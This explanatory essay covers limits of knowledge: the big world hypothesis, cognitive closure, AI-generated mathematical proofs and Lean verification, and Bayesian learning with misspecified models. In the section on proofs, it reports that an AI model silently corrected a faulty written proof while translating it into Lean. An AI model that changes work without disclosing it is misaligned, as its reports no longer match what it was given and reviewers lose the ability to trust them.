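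*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two tests for an artificial environment that reproduces this situation. There should be no diminishing returns to an agent's capacity, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. Earlier researchers usually got this effect by putting a cap on the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that such caps are arbitrary and hold back agents that would improve with size. They instead place the agent inside its environment, using three definitions:

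- A universal-local environment can simulate any algorithm, and every part of it changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life is an example.
- An embedded automaton is an agent that occupies a finite part of this environment. It has inputs, outputs and an internal state, with one rule for choosing outputs and another for updating the state.
- Interactivity is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus its complexity given the agent's past behaviour. Behaviour includes both inputs and outputs.

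An agent that repeats one action forever has almost no interactivity, because its future is simple. An agent that behaves randomly also has close to zero interactivity, because its future is complex but can't be predicted from its past. High interactivity requires behaviour that is both complex and predictable from past experience.

Any embedded automaton has a finite internal state, so it cannot produce every behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that an agent's maximum interactivity rises with its capacity. Their proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour, although their definition includes outside inputs. If the environment kept sending a tiny agent the same long random message, the agent's future would be complex but predictable from its past. The upper limit therefore seems to require an agent that controls its own inputs.

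Lewandowski and colleagues' main result is that an agent that tries to maximise interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. They measure interactivity using prediction error instead of Kolmogorov complexity, which is generally uncomputable. Interactivity is then the error of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are the same and interactivity is zero. If the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular enough for a frozen predictor to predict.

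This proof depends heavily on the agent's goal. An agent that wants to maximise what it gains from learning should not stop learning, but a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees may have nothing more to learn. Lewandowski and colleagues say the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt is a speculative thesis.

In their experiment, there is no outside world and the agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chooses each action from the previous one, and a simple linear predictor forecasts future actions. At every step, the researchers simulate ten actions ahead and adjust the network to widen the gap between the errors of the frozen and learning predictors.

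Networks with the usual nonlinear layers failed to sustain their interactivity, and their actions had no predictable pattern. Networks made only of linear layers sustained it by producing a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor can follow for a while but not indefinitely. Extra width helped these networks slightly and extra depth helped them a lot, though none had more than four layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say that instability in their training method may partly explain why the nonlinear networks did worse. The experiment compares learning methods on an artificial task, so it is not evidence about how big the real world is.

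### What bigger computers change

More computing power cannot make an agent bigger than a world that contains it, and it does little to extend brute-force tables. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate of the memory in all the world's computers in 2001 was 10²¹ bits, enough for a flood table covering 69 fields. With a million times as much memory, the table could cover 89.

Extra capacity helps far more when the world is regular. With just one more number and a calendar, the river gauge no longer had to track the seasons. For a task of fixed complexity, bigger computers can therefore remove the need for continual learning, which makes the big world hypothesis less relevant to that task.

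Many tasks do not stay fixed, however. Meulemans and colleagues note that an environment with other learning agents changes as those agents learn. If a trading firm buys a faster computer, its rivals may buy one too.

In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) contrasts the big world hypothesis with Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that deep neural networks will keep converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Both could be true, since large networks might converge on the same model of how rivers usually respond to rain even if none had enough capacity to represent every field and blocked drain that affects one valley tomorrow.

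## Whether parts of reality are closed to human minds

More memory can help a forecaster who runs out of it, but not a mind that could never form the right concepts. The British philosopher Colin McGinn named this condition in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property or theory.

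McGinn argues from the limits of other species. A monkey presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, but electrons still exist. A property can therefore be real and natural yet beyond a given kind of mind, and McGinn sees no reason to exempt humans.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets three conditions for closure: the obstacle must lie in the mind, hold in principle and be complete. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe is not closure, because a cleverer creature in the same place could not do so either. The limit that Wolpert's theorem sets on inference devices is not closure either, because it applies to every possible predictor.

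In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between problems, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, and mysteries, which will always elude them. An unsolved problem and a mystery look the same to the people working on them. In the seventeenth century John Locke thought that the true science of matter was permanently out of human reach, and McGinn admits that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

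### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn's own candidate for a mystery is how the brain produces conscious experience. His argument has five steps:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness. Brains cause experiences, and McGinn rules out miracles here just as biologists do for the origin of life.
2. Introspection cannot reveal P. Someone who attends closely to a pain learns what the pain is like, but nothing about how neurons produce it.
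3. Looking at the brain cannot reveal P. The senses present things as laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could make it intelligible that a piece of tissue has experiences.
4. Inference from brain data cannot reach P. People form concepts of unobservable things by extending what they observe, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. Physical data need only physical explanations, so a scientist who is explaining brain data never needs P.
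5. Humans have no other way to form a concept of P, so they are closed to it.

McGinn also argues that no human can understand a general theory of how brains produce experience. Such a theory would cover bats' experiences, and McGinn thinks that anyone who understood it would know what echolocation is like for a bat, something humans cannot conceive of. The argument does not rule out humans understanding a theory that covers only human experience.

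McGinn's claim about inference from brain data is his most doubtful. Scientists never need to mention experience to explain a brain scan, but they also have people's reports of what they feel. They can record both and ask why they vary together. Explaining that link might require a concept that neither set of data requires by itself. McGinn cannot imagine what such a concept would be like, but nobody in 1600 could have imagined an electromagnetic field.

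If McGinn is right, greater intelligence of the human kind would not solve the mind-body problem. He says that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still be stumped if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He leaves open whether a very different mind could solve it, perhaps one that thought about brains the way people think about numbers.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for a more general limit in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module is a specialised mental system that handles one kind of input and cannot use most of what the person knows. For example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. A mind made only of modules could solve only the kinds of problem its modules were suited to. Fodor thought that humans also have general-purpose reasoning, but that they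 are still limited because they can form hypotheses only from the concepts available to them. If the basic concepts are innate, some thoughts cannot be built from them. Psychologists such as Susan Carey disagree that they are all innate, and argue that children acquire new basic concepts as they learn.

### The cost of intelligence

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives an evolutionary reason to expect that parts of reality are closed to human minds. Gram for gram, brains use more energy than any other organ except the heart and liver. Advanced abstract intelligence also seems to have been very rare in the history of life, unlike vision and immune defences, which are complicated too. Wolpert explains this by arguing that the drawbacks of intelligence usually outweigh its benefits to an animal. Natural selection should therefore have left humans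 with little more intelligence than they needed to forage in Africa. If a complete science requires an ability that neither helped foragers nor came as a by-product of one that did, humans don't have it.

This conclusion follows, but nobody knows whether a complete science requires such an ability. Foragers had no use for particle physics either, yet humans learned to do it, so by-products of evolved abilities clearly matter a great deal. Wolpert raises this puzzle himself.

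He also offers a statistical argument, which he calls "admittedly crude". Each of the billions of other species that have lived on Earth lacks some ability needed to understand reality fully, because none of its members could follow all of human science. Humans are the only species that might have every ability needed. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of success in the next trial after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a billion species and no successes, the rule gives humans about a one-in-a-billion chance of having all the abilities.

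The inference is not sound. The rule of succession assumes that nothing sets the next case apart from the earlier ones. If a statistician used it to estimate the probability that humans can do algebra, the answer would again be about one in a billion, because no other species can. Humans are plainly a special case in abstract reasoning, and the rule does not account for that.

Wolpert's test compares every other species with humans, so the data are also less informative than they seem. Suppose a teacher loses the answer key and marks thirty exam papers against the best one. The other twenty-nine will fall short whether or not the best paper is perfect, so their marks are almost no evidence about its quality.

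Wolpert's better argument does not need the formula. A theory based on scent trails might cover everything ants can detect, but an ant that thought the theory was complete would be badly wrong. Likewise, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human abilities were exactly enough to describe everything. This is a good reason to take closure seriously, but it does not show how likely closure is.

Wolpert thinks the form of human mathematics may be a sign that parts of reality are closed to human minds. Every proof and every sentence is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Mathematicians have theories of infinitely long sentences, but they write those theories in finite papers. Wolpert suspects that this form reflects human language more than reality. A single-celled paramecium cannot conceive of a question, and he asks whether some equally basic notion is beyond humans. Nobody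 could give an example of such a notion, so it is very hard to test whether one exists. One of his suggestions is to ask more capable successors, biological or artificial.

### Whether a question puts its answer within reach

Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's comparison with animals in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it is not puzzled, because it cannot understand the question either. Humans understand the question about consciousness well enough to know what puzzles them. In 2003, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further and argued that understanding a problem means grasping what would count as a solution, so it is incoherent to say that people understand a problem but could never understand its solution.

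For some questions, anyone who understands the question can also understand the answer. Someone who understands "Which of these 300 fields are saturated?" can work out what the possible answers are. That is less convincing for questions that begin with "how" or "why". A five-year-old can ask why the sky is blue, and know that the answer must explain the colour, without having the concepts, such as wavelength, that she would need to understand it.

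The child will probably acquire those concepts when she is older. McGinn describes an imaginary mind that could never acquire them, because all its ideas are copies of things it has perceived. It might notice that water freezes and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of a molecule. The example seems coherent, which counts against Kriegel. Erhan Demircioglu also defended McGinn in a 2017 reply, arguing that Kriegel's criticisms don't rule out closure. Dennett's objection still weakens the evidence from animals, since nobody knows of a species that is puzzled by a question it can never answer.

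Vlerick and Boudry accept that closure is possible but think McGinn argues for the wrong kind. He argues for representational closure, which means that people could never produce the true theory of something. They distinguish this from psychological closure, which means that people could never find the true theory intuitive, even if they had it. Quantum mechanics shows how people can produce a theory without finding it intuitive. Physicists use it to make very accurate predictions, although many say they cannot make intuitive sense of what it describes.

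Much of McGinn's evidence is that people find consciousness baffling. He invites readers to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would remove the mystery, and expects them to fail. Even if they fail, scientists might still write down a correct theory of consciousness that nobody finds satisfying. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction weakens his claim about inference from brain data less, because that claim is about whether people could form the concept of P at all.

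### Extending a mind

People get around many of their limits with tools, which Wolpert calls cognitive prostheses. Instruments let people observe what their senses cannot detect. A radio telescope, for example, turns radio waves into a picture. Writing makes up for a small working memory, which Wolpert estimates can hold about seven items. That is too few for most people to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, but with pencil and paper they need to attend to only a few digits at a time. Mathematical notation lets people reason about things they cannot picture, such as a space with ten dimensions.

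These tools also help people build better tools, and Wolpert thinks this feedback may explain how foragers' brains came to produce modern science. But he doubts that it has added any wholly new kind of ability; it may only have enlarged those humans already had.

In one sense, only the limits on computation itself restrict how far human minds can be extended. Given enough paper and time, a person who follows written rules can carry out any computation that a computer can, and the steps are no harder for a long program than for a short one. This ability is an important difference between humans and ants. It also makes the coincidence that troubles Wolpert less remarkable, because any mind that reaches this threshold can follow every procedure that any computer can.

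However, a person can follow a procedure without understanding it. A clerk could work through a weather model by hand and not know it was about weather. Each person also has only a few decades to think, and more paper does not extend them. Machines can now produce mathematics much faster than people can read it.

### Proofs that nobody has followed

On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*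 (2026).

Outside experts have checked only parts of this material. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group about how to publish the work, but that the group has not endorsed the findings.

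Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects, so at least one outsider has run a good part of the code. Aryal was measuring the structure of the proofs, not checking that each formal statement matches the theorem OpenAI claims. Lean can confirm only that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, so a person still has to check that those definitions match what mathematicians mean.

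A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². The model silently corrected the mistake, and Lean accepted the result.

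Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in a separate OpenAI result from September 2026, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. OpenAI claims that solutions to these equations can break down in a finite time. For one estimate, the written proof assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code assumes five. Bastounis and his co-authors think the Lean code supports the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the code does not verify it. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

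In a third case, people checked the formal statement without fully understanding the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November. They had checked that the roughly million-line Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

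### Knowing without comprehending

If Lean accepts a proof and experts have checked the formal statement, people can know that the theorem is true without following the argument. Passengers know in a similar way that a bridge is safe, because they have good reason to trust the engineers.

Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even without understanding its proof. One of the 722 manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. A programmer who knows this can stop looking for a fast general method that does better, and mathematicians can use the theorem in their own proofs.

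But they do not learn from any of this why the theorem is true. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs were yet understood by any human. A verified proof that nobody understands therefore adds to human knowledge, but it adds to comprehension only if someone later works out the ideas in it. Vlerick and Boudry describe a similar situation, in which people have a true theory but cannot make sense of it, though with these proofs the difficulty may be temporary.

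OpenAI's proofs may be hard to follow partly because they are poorly written. Aryal found that 40% of them are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library. Proofs can also be shortened by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieve only 31% of this possible shortening, compared with 73% in mathlib. People or machines could remove this clutter, which might make the proofs easier to follow.

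The proofs are not closed to humans in McGinn's sense either. Their statements use human concepts, and a person could check the steps one at a time. At ten lines a minute, a reader could get through the million lines of the Yang–Mills code in about ten months of full-time work. She might still not understand why the theorem is true, because that requires seeing which few ideas the other lines depend on. But there is some reason to think people could find those ideas. The proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

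## Learning when every model considered is wrong

People cannot consider a model that requires a concept they lack. They may also leave out the true model because nobody has thought of it or because it is too complicated to use. Bayes' rule then divides all the probability among the models they do consider, leaving none for the possibility that they are all wrong.

### Where belief ends up

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied an agent whose observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest relative entropy from that distribution. The agent therefore learns the true model if it is among those she considers, and otherwise becomes convinced of the false model closest to it by that measure.

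Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but considers only two models, one with a 30% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance. She starts with equal confidence in each. Her log odds are the natural logarithm of the 30% model's probability divided by the 80% model's, so they start at zero. Each tail adds ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.253, and each head adds ln(0.3/0.8), or about −0.981. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the log odds grow by an average of about 0.136 per toss.

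That figure is also the difference between the two models' relative entropies, about 0.223 and 0.087. The average change in log odds per observation always equals this difference, so the odds come to favor the model with the smaller relative entropy.

After 100 tosses, the expected log odds are 13.6, or about 800,000 to one in favour of a false model. But about one time in ten, the coin lands heads 57 times or more and she favours the 80% model instead. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that she favours the 80% model is below one in ten thousand.

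If her two models are 25% and 75%, they are equally far from the truth. Each head moves the log odds by ln 3 towards the 75% model, and each tail moves them by ln 3 the other way. Her confidence therefore depends only on the lead of heads over tails, and a lead of four makes her more than 98% sure. After 100 tosses, she is at least that sure of one model or the other about three times in four. But however long she goes on, the lead keeps returning to zero and she keeps switching between the models. This is consistent with Berk's theorem, because the set of closest models can have more than one member, and the posterior need not settle on any one of them.

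Biologists often use Bayesian methods to work out the family tree of a group of species from genetic data, but these methods can give implausibly high probabilities to particular trees. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, found that when the competing models are nearly equally wrong, the method tends to support one strongly and reject the others. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents overconfidence in two prominent applications, in economics and neuroscience. It also warns that a moderate change in the sample can easily make a different model appear nearly certain.

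### Why more data do not help

With more data, the agent can learn which of her models fits best, but the data cannot add a model to her list. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Bayesian updating with how scientists treat an anomaly. Measurements of the universe's expansion rate contradict the prediction of the standard model of cosmology. More measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists more confident in their predictions, but a Bayesian posterior would concentrate further on the best-fitting version of the model.

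The posterior also becomes an unreliable measure of uncertainty. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the parameter with 95% posterior probability. If the model is correct and the sample is large, these intervals also contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, a percentage called their coverage. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when the model is wrong, the intervals are centred on the best-fitting value but may have the wrong width.

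One example is a model that assumes the wrong amount of scatter. Suppose a river gauge's random errors have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, but the model assumes 1 centimetre. After 100 readings, the 95% credible interval is the average plus or minus 0.2 centimetres. It should be three times as wide, and it contains the true level in only about 49% of repeated samples. With 10,000 readings, the interval is ten times narrower, but it still contains the true level in only about 49% of samples. If the errors were smaller than the model assumed, the interval would be too wide.

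### A regression that gets worse with data

In the first coin example, the posterior eventually gathers around the closest model. This is not guaranteed when the list of models is very large. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which it doesn't happen, and sets out extra conditions that prevent this failure.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in linear regression, a standard statistical tool. They simulated an outcome that depended on four predictors plus random noise. The Bayesian learner considered 51 models, the first with no predictors and each later one adding the next predictor, up to 50. All the models assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, and the learner did very well when that was true.

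Grünwald and van Ommen then tossed a coin for each data point. On heads, they set all the predictors and the outcome to zero. On tails, they generated the point as before, but with twice the noise variance, so that the average variance stayed the same. The four-predictor model was still the closest to the truth, with the same coefficients as before. The points at zero looked harmless because they lay exactly on that model's line.

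Even so, as the sample grew, the learner put its probability on models with more and more predictors. It predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and adding 50 more useless predictors delayed recovery further. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with unlimited predictors it would never recover, though they have not proved this.

The cause is called hypercompression. At the zero points, all the predictors are zero, so models with very different coefficients make almost the same prediction, but elsewhere their predictions differ. An average over many complicated models is therefore precise at the zero points and vague at the others, which matches the real pattern of noise better than any single model on the list. Bayes' rule gives the mixture more weight as a result, even though the models in it are poor.

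### Learning more slowly

One remedy is to give the data less influence. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power *w*, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If *w* is 1, this is Bayes' rule. If *w* is 0, the agent never learns anything.

For two coin models with equal priors, tempering multiplies the log odds by the learning rate *w*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected log odds after 100 tosses are 1.36 instead of 13.6, so the agent is about 80% sure of the 30% model instead of almost certain. Tempering doesn't change which model is more probable, and a fixed learning rate only delays the overconfidence, because the expected log odds reach 13.6 after 1,000 tosses.

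Tempering works better on the river gauge. A learning rate of one ninth makes the credible interval three times as wide, which is the correct width at every sample size. Jewson notes that in models with several parameters, a single learning rate generally cannot correct all the widths at once.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose the learning rate with a method called SafeBayes. It tries a series of rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it forecasts each data point from the earlier ones and adds up the losses. The loss at each point is the average of the individual models' losses, whereas Bayes' rule in effect uses the loss of the averaged forecast. A mixture of bad models therefore gets a high loss even if its averaged forecast is good. SafeBayes then uses the learning rate with the lowest total loss.

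In the regression experiment, SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayes when the models were correct and far better when they were wrong. It also quickly settled on four predictors. Each regression model is a family of possible coefficients, and SafeBayes tempers every member before averaging over the family, so tempering can change which model wins. It can't change the winner between two fixed coins, because that comparison involves no averaging.

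Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment shows that a common method can fail in this way. They acknowledge that they chose the data to produce this failure, and say that somebody still needs to find out how often real data do the same.

### Learning about something else

Tempering does not change what the agent is trying to learn, but changing the loss function does. Bayes' rule in effect scores each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the data. Generalised Bayesian updating replaces this with any loss the user chooses:

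posterior ∝ prior × exp(−*w* × loss)

Suppose five depth gauges in a still reservoir read 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 12.0 metres, and the last one is broken. If the model assumes normally distributed errors and the prior is nearly flat, the posterior peaks at the mean, 4.0 metres, far from every reading. If the loss is instead the absolute distance between the estimate and each reading, the posterior peaks at the median, 2.0 metres.

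The choice of loss can also determine which model is favored. Suppose a river floods in 2% of years, and there are only two models to choose from. The first gives a flood zero probability, and the second gives it 10%. Under Bayes' rule, a single flood permanently eliminates the first model. But if the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a flood and 0 for none), the first model has an average loss of 0.020 and the second has 0.026. Updating on this loss therefore shifts belief over time toward the model in which floods never happen. That model might be adequate for planning a picnic, but it would be a terrible basis for designing a bridge. The user has to decide which errors matter, because the data cannot settle that.

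The reservoir's keeper also has to set the scale of the loss. Jewson points out that multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the best-fitting parameter unchanged but changes how narrow the posterior is. If she measured depths in centimetres instead of metres, the absolute loss would be a hundred times larger and the posterior far narrower, unless she reduced the learning rate to match.

McLatchie and colleagues propose a different change. They choose the mixture of models whose averaged forecast scores best, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty fades as data accumulate. If one model is true, the mixture shrinks to that model. For the fair coin, it settles at 60% on the 30% model and 40% on the 80% model, because 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. The agent then forecasts each toss with the correct 50% probability but stays unsure between her models, however many tosses she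 sees.

However, there is no simple rule for updating the mixture when a new observation arrives, and the mixture is correct only for the kind of prediction it was fitted to. If the agent treated the weights as her uncertainty about one fixed coin, she would give ten heads in a row a probability of about 4%, when the true figure is about 0.1%.

This approach rewards good averages, which caused the problem in the regression experiment. But the two papers have different goals. Grünwald and van Ommen want to find the single model that predicts with the least squared error. They say ordinary Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score of the averaged forecast.

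### Actions that hide the error

The agent's beliefs about the coin don't affect how it lands. But a farmer or a firm uses a model to choose actions, and those actions determine which data arrive next. Each action therefore has its own set of best-fitting models, as *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) makes explicit. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that beliefs eventually concentrate on models close to the best fit for the mix of actions the agent has taken.

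In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined the resting points of this process, which they called Berk–Nash equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent's action is the best one given her beliefs, and her beliefs include only the models that best fit the data produced by her action, together with anyone else's. Her beliefs can be false and her action a poor one, yet she sees no reason to change either.

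Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack used the idea in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018) to study people who overrate their own ability. Suppose a farmer's skill brings in £20,000 a year, but she is certain it brings in £36,000. Each tonne of fertiliser adds £10,000, but this figure depends on the soil and she has to learn it. The cost of the fertiliser, in thousands of pounds, is half the square of the number of tonnes. Her best choice is to use one tonne for every £1,000 that a tonne adds, which here means ten tonnes.

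She starts with the correct value of 10. Her profit disappoints her, and since she is certain of her skill, she blames the soil. In this simplified version, she uses each amount long enough to average out the weather and then revises her estimate from those years alone:

| Fertiliser (tonnes) | Profit she expects (£1,000) | Profit she gets (£1,000) | Her new estimate of the soil's value per tonne (£1,000) |
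|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 70 | 8.4 |
| 8.4 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 8.1 |
| 8.1 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 68 | 68 | 8.0 |

When she uses less fertiliser, she has to explain the missing £16,000 with fewer tonnes, so she lowers her estimate of the soil's quality further. She ends up using eight tonnes and earning £2,000 a year less than if she had never tried to learn. At eight tonnes, her model predicts her average profit exactly. If she went back to ten, she would expect £66,000 and get £70,000. She might find the same error by checking her old records, unless a few years of bad weather had obscured it.

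Some learning algorithms deliberately try different actions. Thompson sampling, for example, picks a model at random according to its posterior probability and takes the best action under that model. Trying different actions is not always enough to find the best one. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) simulates an agent who assumes that reward is a smooth hill-shaped curve, as a seller might assume about revenue and price. In one case, the true curve had a notch cut out of the top, exactly where the agent expected the best reward. The agent's best estimates of the curve did not settle on a single answer, and its average loss per round stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking towards zero.

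Scientists who use a model to choose their experiments face the same problem. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, simulated a search for two hidden objects that emit a signal. The standard Bayesian method chose each measurement point to gain as much information as possible. When some readings were corrupted in a way the model did not allow for, this method took measurements in the wrong places and failed to locate the objects. A version that found both objects used a loss function that gives less weight to suspicious readings, both when choosing measurements and when learning from them.

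### Finding out that a model is wrong

Updating only compares the models on the list with one another, so the agent needs a separate test of whether any of them fits the data. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013) that such tests are essential to good Bayesian work, even though they lie outside Bayes' rule. In their view, a statistician should treat a model as a conjecture, work out what it implies and revise it when its implications don't match the data.

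The usual tool is a posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many new datasets, and compares some feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data. If the coin-tosser is almost certain of her 30% model, 100 simulated tosses will contain about 30 heads, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The real coin gave about 50. A gap of more than four standard deviations is very hard to explain by chance, although nothing in her posterior shows that anything is wrong.

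*New Phylogenetic Models Incorporating Interval-Specific Dispersal Dynamics Improve Inference of Disease Spread* reports simulations in which researchers could reliably tell whether a model was too simple by comparing the models with one another and then checking each against the data.

Other tests can miss the problem because they never compare the model with real data. Simulation-based calibration, for example, tests whether a method can recover parameters from data that the model itself generated, so a false model can pass. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* reports good calibration for all the parameters of a model of horsefly evolution, but a predictive check showed that the model's assumptions about the shape of the family tree were wrong.

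An agent can also monitor her surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to each outcome. If the 30% model were true, her average surprise would be about 0.61 per toss. If the coin is actually fair, it is about 0.78, and the gap does not close with more tosses. But if a coin alternates between heads and tails, and she believes it is fair and the tosses are independent, her average surprise and the share of heads will both be what she expects. She will find the error only if she counts how often the coin switches sides.

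Forecasting held-out data, which the modeller does not use for fitting, is a good way to expose a model that has merely memorised its sample. The choice of score still matters. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression problem, choosing the learning rate by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, did not work with a logarithmic score. Held-out data also usually come from the same conditions as the data used for fitting. If the farmer set aside half of her years at eight tonnes, her model would forecast their average profit perfectly.

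Two models can also make identical forecasts but differ in what they predict an intervention would do. If people in a town always buy umbrellas when it rains, umbrella sales might predict floods as well as rainfall does. A model in which umbrellas cause floods would then pass every check on past and held-out years. The town would discover the mistake only if it banned umbrellas and floods still occurred.

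## How small errors in a model's equations spoil forecasts

A model can pass every test against past data because its errors are too small for the instruments to detect. Such errors are often harmless. A forecast of tomorrow's river level, for example, might be half a centimetre too high. But forecasting many steps ahead means feeding each result back into the equations, and in some systems each step magnifies the earlier errors.

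In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the outcome completely. People call this the butterfly effect, after a 1972 talk in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Frigg and colleagues argue that small errors in a model's equations are worse than small errors in its starting state. Thompson (2013) named the effect of errors in the equations the hawkmoth effect, because hawkmoths are better camouflaged than butterflies.

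### The fish pond

Frigg and colleagues simulated a pond of fast-breeding fish and compared two forecasters, one who knows the true law of the population and one whose law is slightly wrong. Write *r* for the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The second forecaster uses the logistic map, a standard equation in ecology:

next week's *r* = 4*r*(1 − *r*)

If the pond is 30% full this week, he expects it to be 84% full next week, because 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. The true law gives a figure that is lower by 0.08 × *r*(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*r*)², which is never more than 0.005, or half a percentage point of the pond's capacity.

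The table shows one population over ten weeks. The third column uses the true law but starts a tenth of a percentage point too high. The last column starts at exactly the right value but uses the logistic map.

| Week | What happens (% full) | True law, wrong start (% full) | Logistic map, right start (% full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 53.6 | 53.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
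| 6 | 34.6 | 28.1 | 32.1 |
| 8 | 34.5 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| 10 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 4.3 |

Both forecasts are good at week 4 and useless by week 10. The logistic map doubles a small error each week on average, so an error of half a percentage point can grow to 64 points in seven weeks.

The forecaster with the true law can handle her uncertainty about the start with an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. In the experiment, she takes 1,024 points consistent with her observation and runs each one forward. She divides the range from empty to full into 32 equal bins, and the share of runs that end in a bin is her probability for it. These probabilities become vaguer with time, but they are as good as her information allows. The other forecaster can run the same 1,024 points, but every run uses the same wrong law.

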